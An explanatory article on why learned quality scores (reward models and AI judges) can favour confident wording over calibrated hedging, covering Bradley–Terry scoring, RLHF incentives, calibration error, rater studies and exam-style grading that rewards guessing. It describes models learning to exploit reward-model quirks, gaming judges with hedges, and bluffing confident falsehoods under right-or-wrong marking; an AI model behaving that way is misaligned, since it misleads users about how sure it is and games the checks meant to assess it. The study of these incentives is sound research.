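# Why learned quality scores can prefer confident wording to calibrated hedging

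## Learned quality scores, hedging and calibration

A learned quality score is a model's numerical rating of how good a piece of text is. The model is either one trained on judgements of quality or a general language model prompted to grade text. Companies and researchers use these scores to train chatbots, pick the best of several draft answers and rank systems. They do this because human judgement is slow and expensive, and there is no mechanical test for much of what people want from an answer, such as clarity or good sense.

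How confident a text sounds can affect its score. "The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" and "I think the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila, but I'm not sure" name the same city, but the first often scores higher. Scorers may be mistaking confidence for quality, grading schemes may give no credit for expressing doubt, or the direct answer may deserve the higher score. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the scores are produced.

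### From comparisons to a number

A reward model learns from preferences to give each answer a single number. These preferences usually come from comparisons in which someone reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for much later work, people ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Some developers now use another language model to pick the better answer.

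Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, and adjust the whole until the numbers agree with the recorded choices. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, makes "agree" exact. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

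P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose the plain answer about Vanuatu scores 2 and the hedged one scores 1. The difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, so raters should pick the plain answer in about 73 of 100 pairs. With a difference of 3, they should pick it in about 95. Adding 50 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score means little unless it is compared with another answer's score.

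Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the plain answer and 1.31 if they chose the hedged one. The correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong in the hedged case.

The formula can also estimate the score gap from raters' choices. If raters choose the plain version 55% of the time across many pairs that differ only in wording, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. The calculation doesn't include the raters' reasons, so a rater who knew the answer and liked seeing it put directly counts the same as one who knew nothing about Vanuatu and liked the tone.

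### How the number trains a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model answers thousands of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the language model would learn to exploit quirks of the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models' probability distributions differ. β sets the strength of the penalty.

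A small gap in score can produce a large difference in the model's behaviour. At the exact optimum of that objective, the odds of one answer over another equal their starting odds multiplied by e raised to the score gap divided by β. The gap of 0.2 from above corresponds to a 55–45 lean among raters. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out writing the plain and hedged versions equally often, that gap makes it write the plain one about seven times as often as the hedged one. This is not a forecast, because real training runs stop well short of the optimum and answers differ in much besides tone, but it shows that the model's lean can be stronger than the raters'.

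When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers often reward correct answers directly instead of using a reward model. Current training recipes combine both methods.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade other models' answers. In pointwise grading, it sees one answer and returns a score, say from 1 to 10; in pairwise grading, it sees two and returns A, B or a tie. Judges were first used as a cheap way to rank chatbots, but they now also supply rewards for training. *EvoRS* (2026) surveys many methods in which a judge applies a rubric, a written list of criteria, to tasks that no program can check.

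Lambert's textbook reprints an influential prompt for comparing two answers from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It gives no instruction about how confident an answer sounds.

Pointwise and pairwise judgments can disagree even when the same model makes both. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran GPT-5 both ways on 7,000 pairs of answers. Pointwise scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, largely because the judge used only about twenty distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100. When the judge compared the same answers directly, it tied in 3.9%. Where the pointwise scores tied but the reference labels rated one answer higher, the pairwise judge picked that answer 78.5%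 of the time. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents contradictions in which the answer with the lower pointwise score wins the direct comparison. A slight preference for confident wording could therefore be lost in the rounding of pointwise scores and still decide a pairwise comparison.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, use "bias" only for verdicts that shift systematically with features irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answers stays fixed. A judge that picks the wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge has made an error, not shown a bias. They list "assertiveness bias" among twelve biases. Classifying a preference for confident wording this way assumes that tone is irrelevant to the task, and people who think a direct answer is a better answer will disagree.

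### One question, five answers

Suppose a language model is asked "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" and assigns 60% probability to Port Vila, the correct answer, and most of the rest to Luganville, another town in Vanuatu. It could answer in at least five ways.

| Form | Answer | What a reader learns about the 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | "I'm certain it's Port Vila." | A false impression of near-certainty |
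| Plain statement | "It's Port Vila." | Nothing explicit |
| Hedge | "I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not sure." | That there is doubt, though not how much |
| Stated number | "Port Vila, 60% confident." | The figure itself |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | That there is doubt, but not the best guess |

A strengthener is a phrase that raises the certainty an answer expresses, and a hedge (some papers say "weakener") is one that lowers it. A plain statement has neither, but readers treat it much like a strengthened one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengtheners. After a hedge, they chose to look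 the answer up about 90% of the time.

The same team fed openings of this kind to a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain opening with the average score would beat an average hedged one more than 99% of the time, though neither includes the name of a city. The size of the gap may be unreliable, since it is unusual to score replies that break off before the answer. The more interesting result is that strengtheners scored well below plain openings, so "confident wording scores better" is too simple a summary even for this one model.

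A cleaner test uses a minimal pair, two complete answers with the same content that differ only in tone. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) pairs "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" and completes both with the same answer.

### Tone, confidence, correctness and warrant

Anyone can read an answer's tone from its text, but the model's confidence, such as the 60% in the example, has to be estimated. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods into three families: reading the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer, asking the question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back, and asking the model how sure it is. These methods can give different figures, so "the model is 60% sure" always means 60% by a particular method. *Same Answer, Different Confidence*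 (2026) reports that, for the same answers, which signal looks better can also depend on how the comparison is set up.

Correctness depends on Vanuatu and on nothing about the writer. "I'm certain it's Port Vila" is correct whoever writes it.

Warrant concerns whether the certainty expressed matches the grounds the writer had. In the example, the strengthener is correct but unwarranted, because the model had grounds for about 60% confidence and claimed far more. If a different model had evidence pointing slightly towards Luganville and wrote "I think it's Luganville, but I'm not sure," its answer would be false but its confidence would be warranted. Training on correctness alone cannot distinguish warranted from unwarranted confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one treats a lucky guess the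 same as a correct answer based on knowledge.

A model can be very confident on poor grounds, so its confidence can't stand in for warrant. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) graded models' recommendations into four levels of warrant and compared the grades with the models' stated confidence. The rank correlation ranged from 0.219 to 0.641 across seven models. Using only four grades produces many ties, which generally put a perfect correlation of 1 out of reach, but ties don't explain all of the mismatch. One model reported 95% confidence in a decision that the study graded as having no warrant. Wording can therefore be honest, in that it accurately reports the model's confidence, and still express more certainty than the evidence supports.

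### Calibration

A single answer can't show whether 60% confidence was justified, because Port Vila either is the capital of Vanuatu or is not, so calibration has to be checked over many answers. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. For example, about 60% of the answers it holds with 60% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, we group the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The following example uses an invented model with 100 answers.

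| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| **All** | **100** | **69** | | | **ECE = 7.5 points** |

The model is well calibrated when it is unsure and overconfident when it is sure.

The measure has blind spots. If a model attaches the same confidence to every answer, ECE reduces to the difference between that confidence and its overall accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% therefore scores a perfect zero, though its figures never separate a good answer from a bad one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, draw out a further consequence. Let two models both claim 100% on everything, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%.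 Their errors are 10 and 40 points, although they express confidence in exactly the same way. When the researchers compared real models on equal terms, by matching them for accuracy, the model that had looked better calibrated often lost its lead. (Proper scoring rules, which reward a stated probability most when it is the one believed, are another tool for judging such figures.)

ECE also requires numerical confidences, and most answers contain none. The philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* by DeVilling (2025) gives an example. A model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it phrases every reply as "The answer is X." A reader who takes those statements as certain overestimates the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. The model's wording is badly miscalibrated even though its internal confidence is not, so any report of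 calibration has to specify which of the two it covers.

### What the text hides

A model that gives Port Vila a 60% probability and one that gives it 99% can both write "It's Port Vila." A reward model computes its score from the question and the answer, so it gives both responses the same score. An AI judge's verdict may vary from one run to the next, but it has no basis for favouring either model.

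Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, turn this into a theorem. Their supervisor sees the text of an answer and can verify it only if the check fits within a budget. When it does not, the supervisor cannot tell a grounded answer from a plausible fabrication with the same wording, so both earn the same reward and push training in the same direction. Their example is a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study, when the study may not exist. The result depends heavily on the budget. The theorem does not apply to a rater who has time to look up the answer, such as the capital of Vanuatu, and Mason and Anand apply it to systems in use, where checks must be quick, and not to carefully prepared training data.

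A scorer may also need no check, because it has already learned the relevant facts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) traces a reward model's score word by word through answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" For "It is Rome", the score dips over the first two words and jumps at the third. For "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia, it falls again at the end. Such knowledge can help a scorer rank answers sensibly. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model able to do the task should rank the direct correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one, and finally the direct wrong one.

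Yet that order depends on whether the named capital is correct, not on how confident the writer is. A model that is only 60% sure still gets the top score for "It's Port Vila." Its guessing becomes visible only over many such questions, when four in ten of its unhedged answers are wrong and rank lowest.

People can also give the scorer information that the answer does not contain. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes aids such as a reference answer, which makes up for what the scorer does not know about the subject. Information about the writer is harder to get. Mason and Anand propose exporting the probabilities that the model computed as it wrote, which the finished text leaves out. Without either kind of help, a score computed from text is the same for a given sentence whether its writer knew or guessed. The scorer can then reward a claim for being well supported only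 by drawing on its own knowledge.

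## The view that scorers mistake assurance for quality

One explanation of why confident wording scores well is that raters mostly judge answers by what is visible in the text, because checking facts takes more effort than reading. A rater who knows nothing about Vanuatu, for example, could grade an answer about its capital by looking the capital up, but it is easier to go by how sure the writer sounds. On this view, raters take assurance as a sign of knowledge and reward it. A reward model learns the same preference from their choices, and training on that model's scores makes chatbots sound sure, even if nobody involved wants confident errors.

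### Why a rater would go by tone

Having workers check answers for errors costs more than asking only for an overall score. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.60 to search a pair of chatbot answers for errors, and told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took under three minutes. Workers who gave only an overall score earned £0.30 a pair, which at the same hourly rate leaves less than a minute and a half to read a prompt and two answers. Workers also agreed less on harder judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

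*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons preference data goes wrong, because hurried annotators "may rely on heuristics or superficial features". It also lists forced choices. A rater who can't tell whether Port Vila or Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu still has to pick an answer.

Tone is a reasonable fallback, since people who know a subject usually sound surer than people who don't. Psychologists call relying on it the confidence heuristic, after a 2004 study by Paul Price and Eric Stone. Participants compared two imaginary financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise, one with moderate, well-calibrated figures and the other with extreme, overconfident ones. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser more knowledgeable.

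Confident wording from chatbots has also been some evidence that their answers are correct. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models from 2023 to express their certainty while answering four-option multiple-choice questions. Answers containing expressions of confidence were right 53% of the time, and answers containing hedges were right 32% of the time. A rater who knew nothing about the subject and always chose the more confident answer would have done better than chance.

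People are also slow to stop trusting a confident tone. The same team ran a 50-round trivia game in which players chose whether to rely on an AI agent or look the answer up, and got feedback after each round. In the version where the agent sounded confident only when it was right, players made the correct choice 97% of the time. In another version, the agent gave five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players relied on 81% of its confident answers in those rounds, although only 66% were correct.

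Judging answers by how assured they sound works as long as assured writers tend to know more. Training a chatbot on those judgments makes assurance a poor guide to knowledge, because the chatbot can learn to drop "I think" without learning anything about the subject.

### Hidden instructions to sound sure

The main experimental evidence that raters judge by tone comes from the same 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues. They had five language models, now several generations old, summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Using hidden instructions, they asked the models to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if unfamiliar with the topic, or to answer authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two other instructions varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs from 1 to 5, a second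 marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves then checked 300 of the outputs.

The table gives the percentage of outputs, excluding refusals, marked as containing each kind of error. An inconsistency is a place where the output misrepresents the request, for example by misreporting the article it summarises.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
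|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd's order is the reverse of the researchers'. The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive outputs, where the crowd found the fewest. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong and probably explains the researchers' low count. But length can't explain why the crowd marked more errors in the cautious outputs than in the others. The inconsistency columns are also revealing, because raters could find those errors by checking the article on their screens, without outside knowledge.

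The researchers concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased, and they did not check every output. Even so, a few debatable judgments are unlikely to explain a reversal in both kinds of error.

How tone had this effect is less clear. Raters may have taken it as evidence about the facts, or it may have affected their whole impression of the answer. In an earlier part of the study, raters saw some answers that belonged to a different prompt. They rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although showing an answer under the wrong question doesn't change its facts. Raters' general impression of an answer evidently affects how they judge its accuracy.

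The study's other well-known figure, a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, deserves less weight. The third group was asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and calling an answer persuasive is already a kind of praise. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues removed refusals from the error comparison but don't report removing them from the correlation, and in their earlier analysis of 900 outputs, refusing was the fault that lowered quality scores most.

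The instruction also changed content in milder ways. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe when it had no special instructions. Under the cautious instruction, it replied that it knew little about sloe gin and offered to explain regular gin. A rater who preferred the recipe was choosing the response that answered the question. The researchers say they can't tell whether assertiveness raises perceived quality or good answers come across as assertive.

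The instructions also affected quality scores unevenly. The assertive instruction raised them slightly above the baseline, while the cautious one produced the lowest-rated outputs.

### A penalty on hedges

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024 shows the same lopsidedness. It scored strengtheners about three points below plain openings, and hedges lower still. The human participants relied on strengtheners slightly more than on plain openings (89% against 86%), so they did hear strengtheners as more certain. The reward model's scores therefore fit a penalty for hedging and a milder penalty for any comment on one's own certainty.

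The team then searched the four preference datasets behind that reward model for hedges and strengtheners. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

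These differences are small. Whether 9% means a ratio or percentage points, it implies a Bradley–Terry gap of only 0.1 to 0.2. The reward model's gap between plain openings and hedges was 5.9, some thirty to sixty times as large. Part of the reason must be that a hedge in the preference data is a few words in a text that may differ from its rival in many other ways, while the opening phrase in the reward-model test was the whole reply. Neither number measures how much a hedge lowers the rating of a complete answer, and anyone who treats the reward model's score as a measure of raters' prejudice against hedging will greatly overestimate that prejudice.

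Fein and colleagues provide more direct evidence with their minimal pairs. In 2026 they tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study and others at or near the top of a current leaderboard. When the answer was wrong, all five scored the version without the hedge significantly higher. Helpfulness, length of explanation and refusals can't explain this, because the two versions differ only in their opening. The penalty therefore persists beyond the 2023 models and datasets in which researchers first noticed it. The comparison didn't include strengtheners, so it doesn't show that reward models give higher scores for extra certainty.

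### What a small tone term does

A simple formula shows how even a slight penalty on hedges can matter:

score = a × correctness + b × tone

Correctness is the scorer's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the answer is right. Tone is 1 for a plain statement and 0 for a hedge. The weights a and b are in Bradley–Terry units, so when two scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring answer wins about 62% of comparisons.

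Suppose a scorer compares a hedged right answer ("I think it's Port Vila, but I'm not sure") with a plain wrong one ("It's Luganville"). The hedged answer leads by a times the difference in estimated correctness, minus b, where a is the weight on estimated correctness and b is the bonus for confident wording. It scores higher only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeds the wrong answer's by more than b/a. With a = 3 and b = 0.5, that threshold is about 17 percentage points.

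| What the scorer believes | Difference in estimated correctness | Lead of the hedged right answer | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Vila, for certain | 1.0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Port Vila 60%, Luganville 40% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 52% |
| No idea | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

In this example, correctness has six times the weight of tone, and a well-informed scorer nearly always gets the comparison right. The less the scorer knows, the more tone affects the result. Scorers tend to know least about obscure questions, which are also where a language model is most likely to be unsure and a hedge most likely to be warranted. But a specialist can easily grade an obscure answer, and a scorer may not know something the model knows well. Still, a scorer and a model that learned from much the same public text should often have the same gaps in their knowledge.

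Training puts hedged answers at a further disadvantage. A model that gives Port Vila a 60% probability already has a best guess, so it mainly has to learn whether to hedge that guess, not whether to prefer a hedged "Port Vila" to a plain "Luganville". The hedged and plain versions of the same guess are equally correct, so the first term of the formula cancels and the plain version scores b higher, however much the scorer knows about the Pacific. A better-informed scorer will improve the model's choice of city but won't protect its hedges.

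That conclusion assumes that tone adds a separate term to the score. Such a term could not produce the ideal ranking that Fein and colleagues propose, in which a hedge lowers the score of a right answer and raises the score of a wrong one. Existing reward models seem closer to the additive formula. They compute the score as a weighted sum over the model's internal state, and the same team found that hedging corresponds roughly to a single direction in that state. When they removed that direction, the penalty for hedging shrank in all five models.

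At the optimum of RLHF training, a score advantage of b for the plain wording multiplies its odds over the hedged wording by exp(b/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. If a model at first hedges 80% of its answers when it is unsure and 10% when it is sure, training to the optimum would reduce those rates to 2.6% and less than 0.1%. The model would still hedge more when it is unsure, but it would rarely hedge at all.

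Because b and β sit in an exponent, the multiplier is sensitive to small changes in either. If b is 0.1 or 0.2, as the 2024 preference data suggest, the multiplier is only 2.7 or 7.4. Raising β to 0.5 also brings the multiplier for b = 0.5 down to 2.7. By this formula, a modest preference for confident wording among raters could nearly eliminate hedging. Finding out how far it has done so requires examining trained models, and Zhou and colleagues offer an early comparison of models before and after RLHF.

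### Newer audits of preference data

Searching for phrases such as "I'm not sure" finds only what the researcher thought to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead learned the features from the data. For each pair of responses in seven datasets, they took the difference between numerical representations of the two texts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks these differences into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

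| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Uncertainty in place of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions in place of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Answer depends on the person, no firm recommendation | +1 |
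| PKU-SafeRLHF | Tentative language in place of assertive statements | +3 |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive guidance in place of hedging or refusal | +9 |

Some of these effects are larger than the 2024 search suggested. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, a drop of 14 points means that the more uncertain response wins about 43% of the time, which implies a score gap of 0.28. The figure for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, implies a gap of 0.43. If β is 0.1, these gaps correspond to multipliers of about 17 and 71.

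But most of the features mix tone with something else. "Uncertainty or deflection" covers both responses that answer with a caveat and responses that don't answer. Many people would mark down the second kind for good reason, and in Chatbot Arena outright refusals lose 31 points. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, has one feature that mixes tone with refusal and one that covers tone alone. On the first, responses gain 9 points for giving definitive guidance where the other response hedges or refuses. On the second, which contrasts only tentative with assertive language, the tentative response comes out 3 points ahead. That difference is too small to show a preference for hedging, but it gives no sign of a penalty for it.

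The PRISM results also fit the view poorly. Its annotators talked with chatbots about values and contested topics, and they gave lower ratings to definitive opinions as well as to uncertainty. They seem to have wanted balanced answers that engaged with the question, and a single term for tone can't represent that preference.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so their audit covers advice, opinion and conversation. It can't show whether raters miss factual errors in confidently worded text, which is what the 2023 experiment tested. The effects are also correlations, though the team points out that a reward model can learn a feature that merely accompanies raters' choices. In their example, HH-RLHF, annotators may have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, and a model trained on their choices may learn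 to avoid any expression of uncertainty. In that case the raters would have made no mistake, and the error would have arisen when the reward model generalised from unhelpful deflection to honest doubt.

### Whether raters are mistaken

The view also assumes that people who reward confident errors fail to notice them. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ruled this out in *Fool Me, Fool Me*. They showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events that the model could not know about. In one reply, ChatGPT admitted that it might not know the answer, and in the other it gave false information. They told participants that each pair contained one of each. Participants preferred the false reply in 69.6% of 355 choices.

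A second experiment gave 80 new participants a reason to care about the truth. After choosing a reply, they had to say whether a statement in it was true, and if they were wrong they had to wait 30 seconds. They still chose the falsehood 68% of the time. In another part of the study, where the choice was between an ordinary reply and one with its false statements crossed out, the same penalty reduced the preference for the ordinary reply from 60% to 51%.

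Ignorance of the facts can't explain these choices. Participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence when asked directly, and some commented that an admission of ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more. If this result held generally, better fact-checking tools for raters would not help much. It may not hold generally, because participants had no use for the information in either reply. The honest reply also contained no answer, so the experiment is better evidence about abstention than about hedged best guesses.

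Psychologists disagree about whether people dislike uncertainty. In 2018 Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported eleven studies with about 4,800 participants, who used advice to forecast uncertain events. Participants rated confident advisers higher than advisers who said they were not sure. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. Given a direct choice, they more often picked the adviser whose advice was uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from speaking confidently but not from false certainty. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Price and Stone, whose advisers also gave numbers and whose participants tended to prefer advisers who gave extreme ones.

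If Gaertig and Simmons are right, people object specifically to an adviser's self-doubt, and the studies of language models have tested self-doubt almost exclusively. The cautious instruction of 2023 was to write as if the model didn't know the topic, and the hedge in the 2026 minimal pairs was "I'm not entirely sure". A reply such as "probably Port Vila, about 60%" might fare quite differently. Zhou and colleagues found a hint of this in their reliance data, where 68% of participants relied on "It is likely it's" and 4% on "I'm not sure, maybe it's". But the first phrase also expresses more certainty, so the difference could come from the strength of the hedge rather than its kind. People also don't always react to such phrases when grading. The human judges in EMBER, a benchmark of answers with added hedges and strengtheners, were not swayed by them.

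### From raters to reward models and judges

The last step in the view is that automated scorers learn their preferences from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the two using pairs in which one response had an added flaw such as vagueness, excess length or flattery. Both reward models and AI judges favoured the flawed responses at rates that differed systematically from people's. The judges differed most on length and vagueness. They also chose sycophantic responses, which flatter or agree with the user, about 75–85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. Since scorers differ this much from people on related traits, their preferences about tone may well not come from raters either.

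*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a method much like that of Movva and colleagues on three AI judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One feature contrasted responses built on concrete structures and measurable processes with responses that favoured flexibility or "embracing uncertainty". All three judges leaned towards the concrete responses, while human raters leaned away from them. This is weak evidence about hedges, because embracing uncertainty is an attitude to life as much as a way of wording a claim. But if the judges had simply copied a human distaste for doubt, one would expect the human raters to lean towards the concrete responses too.

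With some scorers, hedging can even raise the score. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images, using a judge that compares the individual claims in their captions. A model could try to game such a judge by writing "possibly" and "appears" throughout, so each caption gets an allowance of hedges that grows with its length. Every hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so five surplus hedges cut the reward by 39%. The designers chose this rate by judgement, without tuning it, to make the penalty small for one extra hedge and large for habitual hedging. In this setting, the penalty guards against a negative b, a tone term that favours hedging.

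## The view that grading gives doubt no credit

Unlike the captioning judge in *ClaimDiff-RL*, most schemes for marking language models' answers have no explicit rule about hedges. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The second explanation of why models sound so sure starts from this marking scheme and doesn't assume that anyone prefers a confident tone. If bluffing earns more marks than admitting ignorance, developers who train and choose models by their marks will end up with models that bluff.

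The best-known version comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. They compare models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, where the best policy is to answer every question. Students learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, but developers still judge models mainly by exams. Damani and colleagues make the same complaint about right-or-wrong rewards in training, which treat abstaining like an error.

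### When a guess pays

Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. The model that is 60% sure of Port Vila therefore has an expected mark of 0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even at 5% confidence, a guess would have an expected mark of 0.05. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never a model's best move, whatever it believes about the answer key, because some answer must be right and so at least one candidate has a better than zero chance of earning the point.

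Taking marks off for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) The 60% model would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from naming Port Vila, so it should say "I don't know". A model that was 80% sure would expect 0.2 and should answer. At t = 0.5 the deduction is only 1 point, and the 60% model should answer too.

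The marking scheme would matter little if models were always sure and right. Kalai and colleagues trace the uncertainty to pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. It has to memorise facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, one at a time. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They add that models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals come up often. A real model would therefore probably be surer of Port Vila than the one in the example, and an obscure person's birthday would be a more realistic case.

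### What the marks reward in practice

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks (standard tests developers use to compare models) taken from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so an invented answer can still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

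The count means more for some of these tests than for others. IFEval asks for things like a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and SWE-bench asks for a software patch that passes a set of tests. A model can fail at either, but it is hard to see what credit "I don't know" should earn on IFEval. Some newer tests count errors separately from abstentions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that on one of them, AA-Omniscience, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues don't think adding such tests is enough, because a model that guesses less will still score lower on all the others.

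OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarizes the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much information an accuracy score can leave out. The last two rows of the table apply the deductions described above to OpenAI's figures.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
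|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Marks with no deduction | 22 | 24 |
| Marks with 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |
| Marks with 3 points off per error | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, even though it makes nearly three times as many errors as the other model. With either deduction for errors, it scores far lower, though both models would do better by refusing every question.

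*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, repeats the comparison and adds a run with an instruction to guess when unsure. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and it overtook o4-mini on accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%. Its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Of roughly 62 extra answers per 100 questions, only about 6 were right. The model had mostly been right to abstain, but doing so had lowered its accuracy score.

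The *Nature* version also tests a simple technique for reducing errors on four leading models of the time. Each model generated two answers, was asked whether they agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Accuracy fell for all four models, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique. When each error lost 1 point, the same technique raised all four scores.

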